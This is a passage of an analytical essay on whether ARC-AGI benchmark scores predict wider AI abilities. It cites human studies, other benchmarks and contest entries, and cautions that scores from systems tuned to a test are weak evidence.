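*ARC-AGI-3* offers some historical evidence. In the year after OpenAI's first reasoning models raised scores on ARC-AGI-1, similar models became good enough at programming to power widely used coding agents. ARC Prize concludes that its benchmark had detected an important new ability. This is plausible, but it is a single episode that the benchmark's designers interpreted afterwards. It also doesn't show that a ten-point difference between two current models predicts anything about their performance on other tasks.

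The paper claims only that reasoning models can automate work in fields where they have enough background knowledge and can check their answers exactly. Marcus likewise expects the best results where answers can be verified. If both are right, ARC scores should predict success at programming better than success at work with no clear test of a good answer.

Evidence from other tests is mixed. Models ranked in a similar order on AutumnBench and on software repair, but the comparison covered only six. GPT-6.2 Astra scored perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 but failed 39 of its 100 episodes with the simulated humanoid. A perfect score on the games does not guarantee competence at physical tasks, though poor control of the robot's hands may explain some of these failures.

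Chollet originally planned to test ARC's validity through large studies of people, and then to examine how useful successful AI systems were at other tasks. In the human tests of ARC-AGI-2, people's scores were not clearly related to their backgrounds. This supports the claim that the puzzles need no special training, but it is not evidence that they predict success in technical work.

Systems built for the competition are the clearest reason to be cautious when comparing scores. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, using an entry that had to run on limited hardware. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard harness, though on a different set of hidden games. These scores don't show that the two systems are equally good at writing software or planning a project, because Tufa Labs had spent months preparing its entry for these games.

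A high score is better evidence of wider ability when nobody has prepared the system for the test, just as skill at chess is better evidence of wider ability in a person than in Deep Blue. For the leading commercial models, only the developers can know whether anyone did.
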